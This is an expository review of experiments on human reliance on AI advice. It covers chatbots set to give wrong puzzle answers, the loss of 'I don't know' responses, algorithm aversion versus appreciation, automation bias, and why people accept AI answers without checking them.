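In Study 1, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, 238 with access to the chatbot and 121 without. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, counting puzzles on which they did not consult it.

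The chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, from 65.3 to 77.0, but it raised their accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Its users solved about 51% of the puzzles because it was wrong about half the time. Participants who happened to get more of its wrong answers were not measurably less confident.

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not make people consult the chatbot more often, and it hardly changed how often they followed its wrong answers (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

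In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Because the same participants received both the payment and the feedback, we cannot tell which of them helped.

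| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Loss from a wrong chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 14.3 points |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

The bottom row makes the result of Study 3 less encouraging. Payment and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles on their own, and measured against this higher standard, the loss from wrong chatbot advice rose from 11.7 to 18.7 points. The increase may be noise, because the no-chatbot figures in Study 3 come from a single puzzle per person, but there is no sign that the loss shrank.

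Participants in Study 3 rated their confidence after every puzzle. They were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, though they were more likely to be correct on the answers they felt surer about.

People who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. However, they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may also have raised their trust in it. Across the three experiments, wrong answers did less damage to people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test and those who said they enjoyed thinking hard. In Study 2, neither trait predicted how often people followed the chatbot.

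### What the 80% figure measures

In Study 1, people followed the chatbot's answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. They chose to consult it on 52.8% of those puzzles, and when they did, they accepted its wrong answer 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% covers only puzzles on which people had already decided that they wanted help, and may have been stuck.

Many people reach the chatbot's wrong answer without any help. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues in which 455 people tackled new puzzles of this type. They gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct one 38% of the time. Some of the people who appeared to follow Shaw and Nave's chatbot would therefore have given the same answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before they saw the chatbot's, so they could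 not tell who had changed their answer and who already agreed.

The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is a better estimate of the harm. Shaw and Nave assigned the chatbot at random, so the two groups should have been about equally good at the puzzles. The difference therefore measures the effect of having a faulty chatbot available, whether or not people used it.

If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, the whole 14.3-point loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles where they did, which is a loss of about 27 points on those puzzles (14.3 / 0.528). People adopted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 80% of them. By this rough calculation, about a third of the wrong answers they adopted replaced a correct one. In the other cases, they would have answered wrongly anyway, often with the same answer.

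Other experiments found very different rates, partly because the researchers counted different things. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75% of the time, people followed 56% to 65% of its wrong advice, depending on what the screen showed them. These figures again include people who would have made the same mistake alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams, counted only cases in which a team first had the correct answer. Teams gave it up for wrong AI advice only slightly more than 10% of the time, even when the AI systems agreed with each other. Quiz players can also discuss answers with their teammates, so the difference in counting probably explains only part of the gap.

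### Saying "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one, but Shaw and Nave did not measure how often this happened. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online because a language model was likely to invent an answer, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did.

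Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the box empty. In the first experiment, people who could consult the AI declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people who could not. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using recorded answers from the AI. This time, people declined to answer 3% of the questions with AI and 44% without it.

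In the next three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for "I don't know". In Experiment 3, a reminder of these rules appeared with every question. In Experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in many search engines.

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
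|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Experiment 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Experiment 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Experiment 3, when no money was at stake, the share of wrong answers (those that were neither correct nor "I don't know") rose from about 40% without AI to 88% with it. People with AI stopped saying "I don't know", and they also got fewer questions right, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers that they knew or could have guessed.

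Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5, respectively.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments. In Experiment 3, for example, money raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

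Money made people rely on the AI less. In Experiment 3, they consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.27 when it was not. In Experiments 3 and 4, money raised accuracy only for people with AI. This makes sense because 10 cents will not help people remember an answer, but it may make them ignore a doubtful suggestion. Even so, deferring to the AI was expensive. Under the payment rule in Experiment 3, the average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

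The scoring may have exaggerated the loss of accuracy. For a question about what vehicle a character drives, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct, so an unaided participant could score a point with this vague answer while someone who followed the AI and wrote "a Fiat 500" got nothing. The AI's advice was also not always wrong, since two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a mainly white football kit, match answers on the researchers' list. Neither point affects the fall in "I don't know" answers.

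### Is it unreasonable to follow the advice?

It is sensible to follow a source that is usually right, even if it is occasionally wrong. Critics of these experiments can argue that participants were doing this, and that the researchers had secretly made the source unreliable. In Hagendorff's experiment, ChatGPT-4 solved 96% of the puzzles and almost never gave the tempting wrong answer. A participant who expected GPT-4o to be good at such puzzles would have been wrong only because Shaw and Nave had altered it. People solved fewer than half of the puzzles alone, so by Liao's rule they should have relied on a chatbot that they expected to do better.

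Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when a system is statistically superior. Nave repeated the point in April 2026 on a call with the news service The Capitol Forum (*Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”*, 2026), saying that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right. He considered the main findings to be that a wrong AI leaves people less accurate than they would have been without one, and more confident.

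These findings do not answer the objection. A driver who follows a misprinted map will do worse than one who asks for directions, and will feel confident until the mistake becomes obvious, but we would not usually call the driver foolish. Shaw and Nave could better reply that their puzzles are easy to check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, not $1.10. When a few seconds of arithmetic would expose an error, it is harder to defend accepting the answer because the source is usually right, at least when the person cares about the result.

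Shaw and Nave argued that if people defer to a chatbot only because they think it is accurate, seeing its errors should make them defer less. In Study 3, feedback reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed from 80% to 58%. That is still high, given that the chatbot was right only half the time and people in the same group solved 64% of puzzles without it. However, people had only seven puzzles to learn from, and those who kept consulting the chatbot may have been the ones who could not solve the puzzles themselves.

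*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence on feedback from four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to argue for the correct answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one.

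When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, though the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

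This suggests that people do adjust to a bad source when they can see that it is bad. But participants could not tell from the conversation alone that the chatbot was wrong. Jones and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard questions. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two options got 47% of them right, which is no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the chatbot's arguments against. Someone in that position may reasonably start by trusting an adviser, but will keep trusting a bad one if nobody reveals the correct answer.

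Marcoccia and colleagues argue instead that deferring to the AI cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because they chose questions on which it usually failed. But the participants did not know this, and, as in Hullman's umbrella example, we should judge a decision by the information available at the time. A person who has no idea what colour the turtle is, and does not know that the AI is making up its answer, has little reason to say "I don't know" instead of following it.

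Because the payment rule set equal gains and losses, answering was the better choice for anyone who thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI in Experiment 2 put their confidence at 73.5, so they were right to answer, given what they believed. People without AI answered more than they should have, since their average confidence was 37.7 but they said "I don't know" only 21% of the time. The AI users' mistake was in what they believed, so the question is whether they should have believed an unnamed AI tool about an obscure detail in a film.

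The effect of money on reliance seems a stronger argument for Marcoccia and colleagues, who conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. In Liao's simple version of the choice, higher stakes do not change whether a person should rely on the model. Yet when offered 10 cents a question, people consulted the AI less and got more answers right. Some of them must have had reasons for doubt that they ignored when nothing was at stake. Ignoring those doubts may still be reasonable, since few people would spend effort on the colour of a turtle for no reward, but the habit would be worrying if it carried over to questions that matter.

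### How often the AI is wrong

None of these experiments measured how often people encounter wrong answers in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave set the error rate at about half, and Marcoccia and colleagues looked for questions that their model would get wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six film questions to newer models in July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an accepted answer to five.

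Relying on a chatbot as people did in these experiments does more good than harm only if the chatbot is right often enough. Based on the figures from Study 1, people would be as accurate with a chatbot as without one if it were right on only 36% of the puzzles. If it were right on 96%, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% alone. These estimates assume that people would consult and follow the chatbot equally often whatever its error rate. They might check a better chatbot even less, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

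The newer models all gave wrong answers to the question about the vehicle, where the correct answer was a 2008 Toyota Aygo. ChatGPT-5.5 answered that the character rides a scooter, Gemini 3.5 Flash that she takes the bus, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 that she drives a 2016 Toyota hybrid. None of the answers included a warning that it might be wrong, so a user who had just received five good answers from ChatGPT would have had little reason to doubt the sixth.

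## When do people reject AI advice?

A person who ignored all six of ChatGPT's answers about films would have avoided one mistake but rejected five correct answers. When an AI is better than the person using it, under-reliance can lead to more mistakes than over-reliance. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, an AI system diagnoses 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, the AI alone will correctly diagnose 27 patients, and the doctor alone will correctly diagnose seven. The doctor would therefore get 27 avoidable diagnoses wrong by always ignoring the AI, compared with seven by always following it.

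Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. Their example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They suggest that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, gets more attention than the opposite error partly because AI errors often look plausible, and partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But ignoring advice can also lead to harmful action, as it did on the Vincennes.

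Companies may also under-rely on algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, though this may be because better-run firms were more likely to adopt algorithms.

### Losing faith in an algorithm that errs

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) paid people for accurate forecasts and found that many still chose the worse forecaster. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers, using application data such as test scores and interview ratings to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

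Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, another made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. After each forecast, participants learned how the student had done. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

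The model's forecasts for those ten students were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by 27. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on oneself. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. They also had less confidence in the model, but seeing their own errors did not measurably lower people's confidence in themselves.

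The model's advantage was much larger when people ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing its forecasts still made them less willing to use it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts. The model did better for 83% of them, but as a group they were still among the participants least likely to choose it.

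Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. Their explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route will probably still trust their own judgement, but may stop using a satnav that picks one. Researchers now also use the term for giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

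Not all of the data show this double standard. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. In fact, the model got six right and people got two. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected it to get 15 right, and people who had only made their own forecasts expected to get eight right. Experience roughly halved both expectations, although it lowered confidence ratings only for the model.

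Not everyone in this study abandoned the model. Among participants who thought it would make perfect forecasts more often than they would, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people the same advice under different labels. In one experiment, participants guessed the weight of a person in a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below the true weight. Some were told that an algorithm had calculated this figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others were told that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average.

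Logg and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their initial estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. They repeated the experiment with forecasts of songs' chart positions and predictions of how much a fictional person would like a potential date.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from "other people" |
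|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

This tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm is called algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, mostly from a mailing list on judgement and decision making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, they expected participants to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants gave it about 11 points less.

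People may have inferred that an algorithm's advice was likely to be good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets, found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. The word "algorithm" made about as much difference in the photograph task.

People can prefer algorithms and still under-rely on them. In a further experiment with 671 people, the advice came either from one randomly chosen earlier participant or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 participants. People are generally most accurate when they move their own estimate about halfway towards one other person's, but almost all the way towards an average of 314. Participants moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so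 they underused the algorithm's advice more, even though they gave it more weight.

### How both findings can hold

Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model's forecasts preferred it to human judgement or were about evenly split. Those studies show how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, though later writers often cited them as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

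Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, none of whom saw any forecasts before choosing. 88% bet on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when it was their own. People had more confidence in their own estimates than in a stranger's, so some apparent distrust of algorithms may be overconfidence. Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because in one of Dietvorst's studies people chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it.

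A third possible factor is whether the task seems objective. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites a finding by Castelo and colleagues that people are less averse to algorithms when they see a task as objective. Logg's dating experiment fits this poorly, because judging attraction seems highly subjective, but its participants were predicting somebody else's taste. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues describe, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a recommender system's. People may be willing to use an algorithm to predict a stranger's taste but not to choose something for themselves.

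### Capability and personal treatment

Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors tried to reconcile the conflicting results. Their meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), covered 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Their Capability–Personalization Framework predicts that people will prefer AI to humans only if they see the AI as more capable and personal treatment as unnecessary. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis because they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

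The meta-analysis reports its results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they preferred humans by a larger margin (d = −0.50). The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four possible combinations, here after the removal of eight outliers:

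| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI does not seem more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The top row supports the claim about personal treatment, because people preferred humans for personal matters even when the AI seemed more capable. The bottom row is less interesting, since we would expect people to avoid an adviser they think is worse. Results also vary widely around the averages. Even in the top-left group, 80% of new results should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies of this kind should still find slight aversion.

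Lu and his co-authors also tested whether they could predict appreciation from how analytical or emotional a task was. They could not, which is some evidence against objectivity as an explanation, though an analytical task is not quite the same as an objective one.

The framework fits both famous papers. A person who sees an algorithm err may stop thinking that it is more capable, and so move from appreciation to aversion. However, the figure of −0.50 measures people's preferences, not whether the AI's advice was right. It therefore doesn't measure under-reliance, since someone who avoids an AI that really is worse is relying on it appropriately.

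### Saying and doing

*AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, so people may speak well of AI advice but hesitate to act on it. A later meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people generally preferred human advice in studies where they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference between human and AI content in studies where they judged it as bystanders. For example, people rated AI health plans as highly as human ones but were more likely to adopt the human plans.

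The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt psychologically distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance. This may help explain why people in Logg's experiments followed algorithms so readily, since a wrong guess about a song's chart position has almost no consequences for them. For the same reason, a survey in which people rate sample advice could underestimate how many would reject the same advice about their own health.

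Aversion to AI may be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research with 76,142 participants, found mild aversion on average (d = −0.21), but almost none in the most recent years. The decline was clearest in judgements of AI's competence or performance, and effects were smaller in more realistic studies. The paper found the most negative responses to robots, whereas Lu and his co-authors found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. Given these conflicting results, a finding about one kind of AI may not hold for another.

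### Do these findings apply to chatbots?

The articles in Lu's meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022. The statistical models in the older experiments gave a number without reasons, and Dietvorst's participants learned after every forecast how far off it was. Chatbot users get reasons in fluent prose and often never find out whether the answer was right. They are closer to Logg's participants, who had seen no errors, which may be one reason people so often follow wrong chatbot answers.

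People may also be more forgiving of a chatbot whose errors they see. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues gave participants feedback. On the fifth and last question, about which participants had felt unsure, the chatbot always disagreed with them. Participants adopted its answer 80% of the time if it had been wrong on two of the first four questions, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

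In another of their experiments, people followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the chatbots more than the humans. The questions had objectively correct answers, so people had little need for personal treatment, which may explain why they didn't show the general preference for human advice. The chatbots may also have argued better. The instructions in the first experiment mentioned only "an advisor", so its results may reflect what the chatbot wrote more than what people think of AI.

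Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a more personal decision and told participants truthfully whom they would be talking to. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. About 150 people discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, a similar number discussed it with another participant, and a third group received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), but average donations did not differ significantly between the groups (£26 after AI advice, £28 after human advice and £30 without advice).

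Very similar advice may explain what looks like another gap between attitudes and behaviour. When advisers suggested a donation, the chatbot's average was £37 and the humans' was £36. People who followed either adviser would have given about the same amount, so we can't tell from the donations which one they were more willing to follow.

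## Why do people accept an AI answer without checking it?

People who asked Shaw and Nave's chatbot about puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem usually accepted its wrong answers, even though the prices of the bat and the ball can be checked with a few seconds of arithmetic. Researchers have four main explanations: people may be paying attention to something else, they may feel that checking takes too much effort, they may misjudge their own knowledge or the system's abilities, or fluent and friendly text may make the system seem more competent than it is. These explanations lead to different predictions about when over-reliance will rise or fall, and to different remedies.

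### Attention

The attentional explanation comes from research on pilots and other operators of automated systems. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Researchers had usually treated the two problems separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both. An operator with several jobs attends to the ones that need manual work and neglects the system that nearly always works, and so is busy with something else when that system fails.

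If this is right, complacency should appear when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and the review found that it does. In Skitka's flight simulator, for example, students who had to follow a moving target as well as watch the gauges missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to announce.

The explanation also predicts that knowing about the problem will not solve it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. On this account, the way to reduce over-reliance would be to remove some of the competing tasks, or to design the system to direct people's eyes to the right place at the right moment.

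Inattention explains errors of omission particularly well, because nothing draws people's attention to what is missing. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of these studies, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than noticing its false alarms.

Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the wrong answers the AI gave them when they asked, even though they had only one puzzle to solve and nothing else to monitor. Romeo and Conti describe an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in people with a single task. In that review, people were more likely to trust a system too much when its output was harder to verify, which suggests that the effort of checking matters even when people have nothing else to attend to.

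### Cost and benefit

Checking an answer takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. A person who wanted to spend as little time as possible on checks and mistakes together would check an answer only if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the probability that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking.

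Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a museum closes. The chatbot gets such questions wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes. Checking the museum's website would settle the question in three minutes, but it would save only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes on average, so it is not worthwhile.

A lawyer can look up a citation in five minutes, but filing a false one might create 100 hours of extra work. Even if only one in 1,000 of a model's citations is false, looking each one up avoids six minutes of work on average, so the lawyer should do it. If the model improves to one in 2,000, the average falls to three minutes, less than the lookup takes. A lawyer who cared only about time would then stop checking, and every false citation the model still produced would go into a brief. On this account, some over-reliance remains even when people choose sensibly, and people check less as models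 improve.

Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile here, unlike in Liao's simpler comparison, which left out the cost of checking.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, after seeing a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. In a practice round with feedback, they saw that it could be wrong. Some participants were also given an explanation, with the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

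| What the researchers changed | What happened to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| A medium maze (25 × 25) instead of an easy one (10 × 10), with no explanation | It rose |
| A highlighted route instead of no explanation | It fell in hard mazes (50 × 50), with no clear change in easy or medium ones |
| A route written out in words instead of a highlighted one | It rose in medium and hard mazes |
| A highlighted route that turned blue after crossing a wall | It fell to 0% in hard mazes |
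| A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent | It fell in hard mazes |

The highlighted route helped only when the maze was hard to solve alone and tracing the line was much easier. A list of directions such as "left, up, right", which takes a lot of work to follow, was no better than no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. In one of those experiments, people answered reading comprehension questions, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

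A weakness of cost-benefit accounts is that they can explain almost anything after the fact. If people do not check, we can always say that checking must have seemed not worth the effort. In their fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore separately measured how much money an explanation was worth to participants. As the account predicts, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

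A false step in a chatbot's explanation is rarely as easy to see as a maze route drawn through a wall, and the explanation may make the wrong answer more convincing. The blue route, which only 15 people saw, made it almost obvious that the AI had made a mistake. A designer could add such a signal to a chatbot only if they already knew which answers were wrong.

Romeo and Conti describe a more realistic test by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Telling participants about possible AI errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not. The information about errors presumably made them think the AI was more likely to be wrong. Stressing responsibility may have done little to raise the stakes, since picking the wrong imaginary applicant had few consequences for them.

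### Do people weigh each answer?

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that many people checked all of a chatbot's answers or none of them, rather than weighing the effort against the benefit each time. The 199 participants saw six multiple-choice factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. They could open a web search with a button next to the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Excluding AI tools and AI summaries, 82 people looked something up for all six questions and 63 never did. People who said they trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked its answer.

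Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to check depends mainly on the user and not on the answer. This fits poorly with the cost-benefit account but does not refute it. Participants earned the same small amount for every question, and the search was always one click away, so only the chance of an error could vary between questions. People did open ordinary web pages more often for questions they rated as hard for the chatbot. They may also have settled on one policy for the whole session, which is reasonable when deciding whether to check each answer takes effort.

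Checking was not very useful in this experiment either. Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, but looking at ordinary web pages was not. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm it. In the formula, d was low, and making a check easier does not help much if it rarely finds the error.

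If this account is right, a chatbot should link to the exact passage that supports each claim, so that users can check it in seconds. It would also help to make the person who saves time by not checking bear the consequences of a mistake.

### Misjudging oneself or the system

Users don't know p, so they have to estimate how likely the system is to be wrong about this question and whether they could do better themselves. If this explanation is right, over-reliance should be worst where those estimates are wrong, and feedback should reduce it even if checking still takes as much effort. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, learning the correct answers reduced over-reliance among people using a chatbot that was always wrong.

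Researchers watched skilled players make these estimates in the quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer on its own, and a wrong early answer lost the team points and its chance at the question. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI, but they had to decide before they knew what it would say. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka", stating 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. Its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

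The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would let it answer. Teams also muted the AI more often on topics where the AI systems were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Muting gained points for eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost points. This is a strict standard, because the researchers worked out the best moment to mute knowing all the questions and how the AI would behave.

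On other questions, teams gave their own answer first and then saw suggestions from two AI systems. When they had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Deferring when unsure explains a lot of reliance, but it was mostly a good decision here. It becomes a problem when people misjudge how much they know or cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

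The AI systems' stated confidence barely helped teams pick the right answer. When teams chose an answer because of its confidence score, they were right 52.3% of the time. They also tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, although an explanation that showed an understanding of the question was a better sign that the answer was right. Teams improved with practice, and their accuracy when the two AI systems disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

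Ordinary users get less practice and less feedback. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot agreed with it less, even when it was right. But participants gave these ratings after answering, so those who had just rejected the chatbot's answer had a reason to say the question was too hard for it.

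Romeo and Conti describe several ways people can form a wrong picture of an AI system. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first. Duan and colleagues found that users carry trust over from one AI system to another, which they rarely do with human teammates. In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, people with moderate knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those who knew most had the best-balanced reliance. The people with moderate knowledge may have over-relied on AI because they overestimated their understanding. If so, a short course on AI could make some people's reliance worse.

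A more direct remedy is to show users how likely the model is to be right. Language models assign probabilities to possible answers, which can help identify doubtful ones, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' confidence with users' confidence in the same answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

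### Fluent and friendly text

The effect of length suggests that people judge an answer partly by how it is written. Ibrahim and colleagues list other features that may have a similar effect. Chatbots ask follow-up questions and express empathy, as a helpful person would, and use citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing, as an expert would. When a person gives a confident, well-organised explanation, they often know the subject, but a language model can produce one on any subject, and it presents invented facts in the same style as real ones.

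Researchers can test this explanation by changing the style of an answer and keeping its content the same. Yazan and colleagues had a model rewrite each of their chatbot's answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!", and randomly gave participants either the warm or the neutral version. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer.

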